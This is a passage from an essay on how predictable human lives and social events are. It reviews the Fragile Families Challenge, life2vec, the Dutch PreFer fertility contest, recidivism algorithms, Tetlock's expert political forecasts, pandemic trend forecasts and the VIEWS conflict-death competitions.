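Here $x_{\text{true}}$ is the best possible set of inputs, perfectly measured, $f^*$ is the true rule that connects those inputs to the outcome, and $\varepsilon$ is aleatoric error, the randomness that no knowledge could remove. A prediction also goes wrong because the model differs from $f^*$, because the outcome is badly measured, and because inputs are missing or badly measured. These errors are called epistemic because they come from a lack of knowledge. A prediction contest measures only the total error. To learn the size of $\varepsilon$, researchers would first have to eliminate all the epistemic errors, and they would have no way of knowing when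 they had done so.

This is right as a point about inference, because the Challenge's scores are compatible with $\varepsilon$ being zero and with it being most of the error. But for the same reason, the argument gives no more support to Yan and Rahal's suggestion that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future" than to pessimism. Yan and Rahal accept that $\varepsilon$ may be large and that some of the necessary data may be impossible to collect.

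The best reply to Yan and Rahal is that some causes do not yet exist when the forecaster makes the prediction. The definition of $x_{\text{true}}$ does not specify a date. If it includes everything up to the day Bella reported her grades, it includes her father's death, but then the prediction is no longer a forecast made when she was 9. If it includes only what existed when she was 9, no instrument could measure the death, because it had not happened yet. There may have been early signs of it, such as an undiagnosed illness, and Yan and Rahal could fairly say that better data would include those signs.

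How much such signs would help depends on how strong they are. Under the earlier assumptions, a medical test that raised the estimated risk of the father's death from 3 to 20 per cent would have lowered the prediction for Bella by 0.17, from 3.06 to 2.89, still far above her actual 1.50. A diagnosis of a terminal illness would have lowered it much more. But the causes of a death in a road accident include what other drivers decide years later. If the world is deterministic, someone who knew its complete state when Bella was 9 might be able to predict even such a death, but no survey or medical test provides anywhere near that much information.

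So the reply gives good reason to expect some minimum error in forecasts made six years ahead with any realistic instruments, though it does not establish how large that error is. It also does not apply to Hennessey, or to most of what happened to Lola. Those circumstances already existed when the children were 9, so Yan and Rahal are right that a better survey could have recorded them.

Researchers can also estimate a floor on prediction error from known sources of chance instead of from failed predictions. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Salganik, Yan and Rahal, did this in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, for a contest to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. They took the ages, partnership status and intentions of 1,231 real women and simulated what would happen if each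 woman acted on her intentions. They used medical research for the chance of conceiving in each month and the chance that a pregnancy would end in a live birth, and they included some births from failed contraception. They then fitted a model to the simulated women using the same three facts. Only those facts and chance affected the simulated births, so the model's remaining errors measured the effect of chance.

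The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect forecast scores 1. In simulations, the highest possible score with the survey data was 0.94 if failed contraception caused 1 per cent of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17 per cent, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned. The best entry using the survey data scored 0.76. Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore rules out perfect prediction, but it does not explain the whole gap between 0.76 and 1.

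This ceiling also depends on what the researchers treat as chance. For example, the simulation assigns each woman's fertility at random. Sivak and colleagues accept that genetic or environmental data might predict some of it, which would raise the ceiling, but they doubt that anyone will ever have all the necessary data, such as biological measurements for each monthly cycle. They also think the true ceiling may be lower than their estimate, because they left out chance in relationships, health and work. They could make this estimate because medical researchers can quantify the chance of conceiving in a given month. Nobody has comparable numbers for what may happen to a child between 9 and 15, so the ceiling for the Challenge's outcomes remains unknown.

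## Population registers, larger samples and newer models

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge may have predicted so poorly because about a thousand families were too few to learn from. Researchers can test this with population registers, the records that a government keeps on every resident, such as income, jobs, education and hospital visits. Denmark and the Netherlands let approved researchers link these records under strict privacy rules. A register can supply millions of cases, enough to train the kind of neural network that has transformed language processing.

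### life2vec

In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used the Danish registers to dispute the pessimistic reading of the Challenge. They wrote that with records this detailed, "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

Their model, life2vec, represents a person's life as a series of short sentences in an artificial language, one for each register entry. It is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which relates each item in a sequence to the others. A salary payment, for example, might become four words for the industry, the town, the income band and the job. The vocabulary has 2,043 words, including 100 income bands and 704 categories of diagnosis. Each sentence also carries the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. The sentences are in date order and run until the end of 2015.

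The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, they hid some of the words and trained the model to predict them from the rest. They also trained it to detect sequences in which they had swapped events around. This stage uses no outcomes, but it teaches the model which events tend to go together. The model arranged all 100 income bands in the right order without being given their meanings. In the second stage, the researchers trained it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after the records end. The model condenses each life into a list of 280 numbers and calculates a risk score from them.

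The table gives scores from the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths that the model predicted and the share of survivors it predicted would survive. Random guessing scores 0.5. The ranking score is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher risk to someone who died than to someone who survived.

| Model | Inputs | Balanced accuracy | Ranking score |
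|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | Dated sequence of events | 0.788 | 0.845 |
| Recurrent neural network | Dated sequence of events | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Simple neural network | How often each word occurs | 0.768 | 0.822 |
| Logistic regression | How often each word occurs | 0.639 | 0.735 |
| Logistic regression | Age and sex | 0.555 | 0.650 |

Most of the improvement over age and sex comes from the records together with a model flexible enough to use them, and little comes from the transformer itself. The simple neural network scored 0.768 and the larger logistic regression 0.639 on the same inputs, so the gap is learning error in the regression. In the Challenge, a four-input regression came close to the best entries, but here the models could learn from well over a million people, and flexibility helped. Knowing the order and dates of events added only another 0.01 or 0.02. Savcisens and colleagues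 prefer a correlation measure on which life2vec's lead over the recurrent network is larger, 0.41 against 0.37. But they did not test gradient-boosted trees, which had done well in the Challenge, so a method that needs less computation might have matched the transformer.

life2vec was less successful with other outcomes. On the same correlation measure, it scored 0.17 for predicting who would leave Denmark. It also missed more of the deaths that came later in the four years. When the researchers looked at five people who died despite very low predicted risks, they found two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack. Register entries may hold few early signs of such deaths, and of the accidents perhaps none.

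### What 79 per cent means when few people die

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was more than 78 per cent accurate. Salganik told the magazine that most people in the age group studied survive, so predicting that everyone will survive is already very accurate. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by giving deaths and survivals equal weight, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would be right in the real population.

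The supplement's scores are consistent with life2vec having flagged about 70 per cent of the people who died and about 12 per cent of those who survived. If 2 per cent of 100,000 people died within four years, a model with those rates would flag 1,400 of the 2,000 who died, but also 11,760 of the 98,000 who survived. Only about 11 per cent of the people it flagged would die. Its predictions would be right for 88 per cent of people, whereas predicting survival for everyone would be right for 98 per cent.

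In this example, people with the flag are still about 15 times as likely to die as people without it, which could help a health service decide whom to invite for a check-up. The flag is much less useful for predicting whether a particular person will die. Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who works on actuarial risk, told Scientific American that actuaries give each person a risk score instead of a yes or no. life2vec's raw output cannot be used as a person's probability of death without adjustment, because the researchers trained the model on a sample with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors. An output of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a much lower risk in the population.

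### The Dutch fertility challenge

PreFer, a Dutch contest to predict births, tested more directly whether a large register allows better predictions than a small survey. In 2024, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak and colleagues published the results in September 2026. The last three rows of the table give the best model's F1 score and the two shares that F1 combines.

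| | Survey track | Register track |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases with known outcomes | 987 | About 4 million |
| Main information | Surveys on family, work, health, values and plans for children | Records of income, work, education, benefits, housing and relatives |
| Valid submissions | 69 | 11 |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Births that the best model found | 66% | 64% |
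| Predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |

Emily Cantrell and Hanzhang Ren had the most accurate entry in each track, according to the organizers, Sivak and Stulp. Both winning models used gradient-boosted trees.

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because a high F1 is easier to reach when more people have children. Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the register's rate of 15 per cent, which lowered the survey model's score to 0.63. They also tested both models on the same people, the survey's holdout group. The register model's mean squared error was higher by 0.03, which is about a sixth of the error from predicting the base rate for everyone. So a model trained on fewer than a thousand survey respondents did at least as well as one trained on four million register cases.

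The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A simple regression using only these intentions had an F1 of 0.64, and just 38 per cent of the survey submissions beat it. Two strong models performed substantially worse when the organizers retrained them without the intentions data, even though they still had many other survey answers. A person's plans may reflect things that neither source records well, such as how a couple weigh the costs of a child.

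Sivak and colleagues also report that the best models scored three times as high as a demographic benchmark based on age, gender, education, partnership and existing children. That comparison overstates the best models' advantage. The organizers counted the benchmark as predicting a birth only when its probability reached 50 per cent, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave them the highest F1. In the register data, a rule that predicts a child for everyone would identify every birth and be right 15 per cent of the time, giving an F1 of 0.26, higher than the benchmark's 0.19. A lower cut-off would probably have raised the benchmark's score considerably.

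When the organizers gave the survey model the register model's prediction as an extra input, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 for the people covered by both sources. They attributed the gain both to register variables that the survey lacked and to patterns that the register model had learned from its larger sample.

### How much a larger sample helps

Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. Its F1 rose from 0.50 with about as many cases as the survey had to 0.59 with four million, and most of that gain came within the first 100,000 cases. For the survey model, the organizers used the registers to fill in missing outcomes, which raised the number of training cases from 987 to 1,688. The model improved only slightly beyond about 1,000 cases.

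A model of fixed complexity should produce a curve of this shape. The part of its error that comes from a limited sample is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases. If 1,000 cases leave an error of 0.05 from this source, 100,000 cases leave about 0.0005, so the next few million can reduce the error very little. The flat curve therefore shows that this model had enough cases, but the model may still have missed patterns in the registers that it had no way to represent. Sivak and colleagues accept that a large sample might help more with other methods or richer inputs.

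However, quite different methods reached nearly the same result. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both had an F1 of 0.57, just below the boosted trees. Combining models did not improve the result, and the top five register models all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child. In the Challenge, teams could have reached similar results because they all had too few examples. That explanation is much weaker with four million cases, though all the teams could still have overlooked the same patterns.

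The organizers' simulation put the ceiling on scores for the register data between 0.88 and 0.96, so chance in conception and pregnancy does not explain the low register score either. Missing information is a more likely cause, along with kinds of chance the simulation left out. The organizers had also withheld data on prescriptions, medical treatments and healthcare costs as too sensitive. A superintelligence might find patterns in the Dutch registers that all the teams missed, but it would have to infer from tax and housing records what survey respondents reported directly.

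If the Challenge's outcomes behave like births, a sample with thousands of times as many families would have raised the scores noticeably without making the outcomes easy to predict. This extrapolates from one outcome, and the Challenge had far more variables per family than most models can use with a thousand cases. Cantrell and colleagues also expect larger samples to improve accuracy with diminishing returns.

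### Language models and life histories

life2vec learned its artificial language from scratch, which takes millions of lives. A pretrained language model already has some general knowledge, for instance that an apprenticeship often leads to a vocational certificate. Researchers can make use of it by writing records as ordinary text, as in *The Book of Life approach* (2025), and then training the model further on the result. In principle, this could supply some of the outside knowledge that a small survey cannot.

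In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied about 65,000 members of a long-running German household survey. They took a language model with 24 billion parameters and trained it on dated lists of events such as school certificates, job changes, marriages, births and diagnoses. Given a life history cut off at a random point, the model had to predict the next event and the person's age when it happened.

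| Model | Correct event | Correct event and age | Average age error when the event is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

The transformer trained from scratch did worst at predicting which event would happen next, which suggests that pretraining matters a great deal with a sample of this size. But LifeSentence beat boosted trees by only 3.4 percentage points on this task. Its large advantage was in predicting when events would happen. Some of that advantage may come from ordinary schedules, such as the length of a course or a period of military service, which make some events easier to date than a divorce or an illness. When Liu and colleagues used the model to predict the date of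 a specified future event, which could be many years away, its average error was 4.2 years.

In the health results, when death was the next event, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10.3 per cent for boosted trees. When it missed a death, it nearly always predicted a diagnosis instead. The improvement over boosted trees is real, but the task assumes that some event comes next, so it does not measure how well the model predicts who will die within a given period. The 29.8 per cent figure also leaves out false alarms, in which the model predicted death but something else happened next.

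Shmatko and colleagues applied the same approach to disease in 2025, training a transformer on British medical histories to estimate the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Covering so many diseases at once is useful, but the model is only about as accurate as existing models built for a single disease.

None of these studies tested the strongest current AI. PreFer closed in October 2024, and LifeSentence uses a small model by the standards of late 2026. Cantrell and colleagues say nobody yet knows how well a new class of models, pretrained on many different tables of data, would predict outcomes in the Fragile Families study. The first attempts to use transformers and language models brought modest gains on most tasks, and no gain over boosted trees in PreFer.

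### Reoffending

US courts already use predictions of whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018) tested one widely used commercial program, COMPAS, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited 400 volunteers online and showed them short descriptions of real defendants, with seven pieces of information about each. The volunteers guessed whether each person would reoffend within two years. According to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), they were right 63 per cent of the time individually and 67 per cent when the researchers pooled their answers. COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time.

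Dressel and Farid also found that a linear rule with two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 inputs. As in the Challenge, the extra variables hardly improved accuracy.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and obtained nearly identical results. But algorithms beat the volunteers in all three of the other datasets they tested. The algorithms' advantage was especially large when volunteers were not told after each guess whether it was right. Dressel and Farid had given their volunteers this feedback, which judges seldom get so promptly. These results give courts a reason to prefer an algorithm to unaided judgement. But they do not refute the finding that a very simple algorithm may do as well as a complex one, or show that either can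 predict with confidence who will reoffend.

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, later ran an open contest to predict whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend. Competitors gave each person a probability of reoffending in the first, second and third year, and the agency scored these forecasts with the Brier score. It received 57 submissions for the first year, 55 for the second and 60 for the third. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* describes a test set of 7,807 people and additional prizes for fairness, whose scoring penalized differences between Black and white parolees in how often a model wrongly predicted reoffending.

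The National Institute of Justice concluded that the winners did substantially better than chance and simple demographic models. It credited both more advanced statistics and extra data from the agency that supervises parolees. This is compatible with Dressel and Farid's result, because their two-input rule included previous convictions, which a purely demographic model lacks. Adding a few facts about past behaviour to a demographic model can improve its predictions a lot, even if adding a hundred more improves them very little.

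The choice of method made almost no difference among the leading entries. Wheeler, a prize-winning competitor, notes in *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* that their ranking often depended on the fourth decimal place of the Brier score. Wheeler's team had altered its forecasts to compete for the fairness prize. This raised its Brier score by only 0.001 to 0.002, but without the change the team would have come third or fourth among small teams in the first round.

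### Which outcomes became more predictable

Balanced accuracy, F1 and the percentage of correct guesses are hard to compare, but each set of yes-or-no predictions has an approximate R-squared. The predictions divide people into two groups, so the breakdown of the Brier score used earlier gives

$$R^2 = \frac{s(1-s)(r_1 - r_0)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of people with a "yes" prediction, $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the rates of the outcome among people with "yes" and "no" predictions, and $q$ is the base rate. The best register model in PreFer predicted "yes" for about 17 per cent of people. Of these, 55 per cent had a child, as did between 6 and 7 per cent of the others. These figures give an R-squared of about 0.27.

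| Outcome | Model | Base rate | Approximate R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth within three years | Best PreFer survey model | 22% | 0.53 |
| Birth within three years | Best PreFer register model | 15% | 0.27 |
| Reoffending within two years | COMPAS | 50% (assumed) | 0.09 |
| Death within four years | life2vec | 2% (assumed) | 0.06 |

The figure for COMPAS also rests on the assumption that it is equally accurate for people who reoffend and people who do not. All four figures would probably be somewhat higher if they were calculated from full probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. The life2vec figure for death depends heavily on the base rate, and would be about 0.18 if 8 per cent of people died. Even so, life2vec, which had the most impressive accuracy in news reports, has the lowest figure of the four, mainly because death is rare at these ages.

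Births stand out because both PreFer models predicted them better than the Challenge's best entry predicted grades (0.19), and the survey model did much better. People decide whether to try for a child and can tell an interviewer, so one question captures much of the cause. Few people can say in advance whether they will have an accident or be laid off. Detailed health and work records predicted deaths much better than age and sex alone. For reoffending, the gains came from a few facts about a person's past, and adding many more variables helped little.

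Extra information improved predictions least for the age-15 outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues studied. Across all 484 outcomes, the median R-squared was 0.03, and the complex procedure's median gain over a regression with a single input was 0.01. Even for the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R-squared was 0.35, the complex procedure added only 0.06.

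## Expert forecasts of political events and social trends

Researchers trained a model on records of millions of Danish lives, but no comparable records exist for revolutions. Governments and newspapers have mostly relied on experts to predict political events. An expert may know things that no dataset records, such as which generals distrust each other, and might therefore predict better than a statistical model. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing whether experts do, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

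### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism. According to WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he asked them about matters inside and outside their own fields, and had analysed more than 82,000 predictions by 2003. The Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave in 2007 gives the number of forecasts as 28,000. Both figures probably refer to the same data, since most questions had three possible answers and an expert who gave a probability for each would have made three predictions in one forecast.

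The questions covered topics such as changes of leader, government policy and economic indicators, and most forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock compared the specialists with random guessing, with educated people forecasting outside their own fields, and with simple statistical rules. The specialists struggled to beat either the outsiders or a rule that projected past frequencies forward. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that more sophisticated statistical models, which predict a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities, beat the experts by a wide margin.

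In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say the 2005 study did not show that experts do no better than a dart-throwing chimp, and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They reject the summary by Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock for *Wired* and wrote that the experts picked the right answer less than 33 per cent of the time, so a chimp throwing darts would have beaten most of them. The study also had no data that bore directly on forecasts more than five years ahead, so it did not show that such forecasting is futile.

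### Knowing something and still scoring badly

A forecaster can know more than a random guesser and still get a worse score, because accuracy depends on both calibration and what Tetlock called discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Discrimination corresponds to the resolution term in the Brier score breakdown given earlier.

Suppose an analyst answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. She picks the right answer 60 per cent of the time but always says she is 90 per cent sure. Her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 per cent. Her knowledge lowers the score by 0.01 and her overconfidence raises it by 0.09. If she made the same picks but said she was 60 per cent sure, she would score 0.24, slightly better than always saying 50 per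 cent.

A bad score can come from overconfidence as well as ignorance, and overconfidence is much easier to correct. Tetlock found that experts' knowledge of a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Better forecasters differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

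One reason is that foxes changed their minds more when events surprised them. Suppose an expert is 80 per cent confident in a theory that gives a coup a 20 per cent chance, while the rival theory gives it an 80 per cent chance. If the coup happens, her confidence in the theory should fall to 50 per cent under the rules of probability. Tetlock calculated that foxes moved about 59 per cent of the required distance and hedgehogs 19 per cent. Collins also reports these figures in *Expert Political Judgment*. In this example, a typical fox would end up at about 62 per cent and a typical hedgehog at about 74. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

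### Is long-range political forecasting impossible?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein drew a much stronger conclusion from Tetlock's results in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which tries to explain why some professionals have excellent intuition and others only think they do. They argue that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some can recognize a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive.

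On this account, political forecasters lack the regular environment. Kahneman and Klein reason that if highly educated experts consistently fail to beat newspaper readers, the problem is probably the world, not the experts. They argue that large-scale history is too complex to forecast and that "the task is simply impossible". Their thought experiment supposes that the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

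If they are right, a superintelligence could not make long-range political forecasts either. But for several reasons, the experts' failure is weak evidence that it couldn't.

Kahneman and Klein describe the comparison group as untrained readers of newspapers, whereas Tetlock and colleagues describe it as highly educated generalists. A tie between specialists and well-informed outsiders shows that specialist knowledge added little, but the events could still be predictable. For example, astronomers and newspaper readers can predict equally well whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

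The statistical models are a bigger problem for the inference. If they beat the experts on the same questions, the experts had failed to use information in past data, so part of their error was learning error. Kahneman and Klein describe the same pattern in their own article. The psychologist Paul Meehl, in a 1954 book, reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical rules with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. The rules were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information the judges had. The models' success does not show that every question Tetlock asked was predictable, however, because a model that extrapolates economic growth well may be useless at predicting a revolution.

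Another explanation from Kahneman and Klein's theory is that political experts get too little practice. Someone who makes a five-year forecast has to wait five years to learn whether it was right. A 30-year career has room for only six such forecasts one after another, and the political situation will have changed each time. A nurse sees far more cases and learns within days how they turn out. Experts would therefore do badly at five-year forecasts even in a fairly regular world.

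The thought experiment is the better argument, and it does not depend on Tetlock's data. Each egg had a roughly even chance of becoming a boy, so the chance that all three would was about one in eight, and no one could have known the result in advance. As with the death of Bella's father in the Fragile Families study, the causes did not yet exist when a forecaster would have needed to know them. The argument is convincing for forecasts made before the dictators were conceived. But Hitler was born in 1889 and took power in 1933, so it applies to forecasts more than 40 years ahead, while Tetlock's experts struggled with forecasts of one to five years. Smaller accidents, such as a heart attack or a close vote, certainly upset short-range forecasts too, but the thought experiment does not show how much of the error they cause.

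It also does not show that everything about the century depended on three people. The growth of cities and the spread of electricity would probably have continued without them. Small accidents may affect only some features of the future, and only forecasts on particular subjects can show which ones.

In his introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, Kahneman wrote that Tetlock's 2005 book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be, to a good approximation, impossible. He noted that Tetlock's message had since become far more positive. This was partly because some people had forecast unusually well over shorter periods in a series of tournaments.

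### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Evidence on longer horizons is scarce, partly because old forecasts are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. But Tetlock had asked a few of his experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score them.

Thirteen people made these forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because change is slow and some of its causes are known. They thought this would give long-range forecasters a fair chance, which they would not have if asked to name the American president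 25 years ahead.

The table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate forecast is unusually hard to beat here because it uses the actual frequency of change in each period, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997.

| Subject | Years ahead | How often change happened | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
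| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it much better than non-experts did, with an R-squared of about 0.5 for forecasts 25 years ahead, compared with about 0.2. On average, the specialists put the chance of a country becoming a nuclear power at 72 per cent in the cases where it did and 9 per cent in the cases where it did not. Border changes were harder to predict, and experts and non-experts both had an R-squared of only about 0.1 at 25 years. Specialist knowledge of borders gave no advantage at any horizon.

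The likely explanation is that much of what leads to a bomb is visible long before the test. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may capture most of what the specialists knew: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions deter it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea in 2006. Border changes more often depend on a state collapsing or on the outcome of a war, and political scientists have no equivalent for these events of the physics that every bomb-maker must follow.

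Some of the remaining error came from poor arithmetic. If an event has a probability $f$ in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over $T$ periods is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

If the risk stays constant, a 20 per cent risk over 5 years becomes 67 per cent over 25 years. People who put the five-year risk at 10 per cent or more mostly raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the increase that a constant risk implies. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced the error, most of all at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues think this is because disagreements about the distant future were largely random. A more careful reasoner would make fewer random errors and fewer errors in extending estimates to longer periods, without any new information.

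However, the evidence for long-range skill is limited. There were 15 proliferation specialists in all, and only three countries became nuclear powers. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years, and India had already exploded a device in 1974. The specialists' advantage persisted among the three countries that tested weapons, so it did not come only from ruling out countries like Sweden. But a sceptic can reasonably call this one success in one period of history.

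The forecasts of nuclear war show how much forecasters' scores can depend on which of the possible outcomes happens. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18 per cent. No attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened, they would have scored worse and seemed complacent, despite having the same knowledge.

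Even so, the study shows that forecasters can sometimes predict political events 25 years ahead when the causes are already in place and change slowly, so long-range political forecasting is not always impossible. The study does not show how many important political questions meet these conditions, and its questions were deliberately chosen because they might.

### Social trends in the pandemic

Many social scientists would say that single events such as secessions are a poor test of their knowledge, which mostly concerns averages and trends. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested them on trends. Trends might be easier to forecast, because averaging over many people removes most of the individual accidents that made the Fragile Families outcomes so hard to predict.

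In the spring of 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of American data on 12 measures. These covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarization, and several kinds of racial and gender bias. The teams forecast monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. In the autumn, 120 teams, some of them new, received six more months of data and made forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021. The organizers also collected first-round forecasts from 802 members of the public, who saw the same data. They calculated further forecasts from three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those in the past), and a straight line through past values.

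To compare measures on different scales, the organizers divided the average size of a team's errors by the average size of past month-to-month changes:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of months of past data and $h$ is the number of months forecast. If support for a party usually moved by 1 point a month and a team's forecasts were off by 3 points on average, the score would be 3. A score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a team forecast badly, because predicting a year of the pandemic is much harder than predicting one ordinary month from the month before.

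The scientists did significantly better than the public on only four of 12 measures. In the first round, they significantly beat all three simple rules on only one measure, a type of gender bias. In the second round, they did so on five, but their errors on political polarization were about twice those of the straight-line rule.

Beating all three rules is a demanding test for a team, since nobody could have known in advance which rule would do best on which measure. The scientists did better than the rules' average on three measures in the first round and seven in the second. They had some skill, but less than one would expect from people who study these subjects professionally.

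Poor measurement does not seem to explain the failures. Support for the parties was among the hardest things to predict, even though the data came from high-quality national polls, while some of the bias measures, whose data came from volunteers on a website, were among the easiest.

The pandemic explains more of the error. The first-round forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the last six, although forecasts usually become less accurate as they look further ahead. Many teams had assumed that the measures would stay near their most recent values. Several instead moved sharply and later began to return to normal, which made the later forecasts look better. The organizers also speculate that the killing of George Floyd, just after the first round began, changed attitudes towards Black Americans in ways that the teams could not have expected.

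When teams that took part in both rounds forecast the same six months again with newer data, their average error fell from 2.54 to 1.99. The Forecasting Collaborative attributes the improvement to the new information, not the shorter horizon. The two are hard to separate because a later forecast always has both. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since a forecaster who can keep updating also gets both.

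Accuracy also depended on the scientists' methods. In the first round, teams that modelled past data significantly beat the public, but the roughly half of teams that used no statistical model and relied on theory or intuition did not. Simpler models were more accurate than complex ones, and teams that had published research on a subject were slightly more accurate on it. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Some of the error was therefore avoidable, but even among the five best forecasts for each measure, a straight-line projection did better about half the time.

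These results all come from one country in one very unusual year. They are good evidence that social scientists could not foresee how a sudden shock would change public attitudes, but much weaker evidence of how well the same people would forecast in a quiet decade, when simple rules would probably also do well.

### Deaths in armed conflict

Forecasters of war have more data. The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), led by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict and has run two competitions to improve them.

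In the first contest, teams predicted how the number of deaths from fighting would change from month to month. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that a rule that always predicted no change beat most of the models on common measures of accuracy. Complex machine learning was still the best individual approach, but even very sophisticated models tended to miss the start of fighting in places that had been peaceful.

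Part of the difficulty is again that the events are rare. In the VIEWS data, 87 per cent of monthly figures for countries are zero, as are 99 per cent of those for the squares of land, about 55 kilometres across, that VIEWS uses for more local forecasts. A forecaster who always predicted peace would therefore nearly always be right, but would miss the cases where a warning would have been most useful.

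For this reason, the second competition asked for a range of possible death counts with their probabilities instead of a single number. Hegre and colleagues show the advantage by comparing two forecasts. One gives a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120, while the other gives a 40 per cent chance of no deaths and a 60 per cent chance of one. Both averages are low, at 1.2 and 0.6 deaths, but only the first forecast includes a risk of disaster.

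Thirteen teams entered 24 models. The teams had data up to April 2024 and forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Their methods included decision trees, transformers, topics extracted from news reports, and searches for earlier conflicts whose death counts had followed a similar path. The organizers compared the models with benchmarks. One of these, Conflictology, simply uses a place's recent death counts as the range of what may happen next.

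In February 2025, Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and local areas, according to PRIO, the Oslo institute. Its closest local competitors were the tree-based models of *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which also used data on geography, natural resources, population, climate and the economy. The ranking was provisional because the forecast period was still running, and eight months is a short test. But Conflictology cannot predict the first outbreak of violence in a country with no recent deaths, so a model with even modest skill at predicting outbreaks should have had a chance to overtake it.

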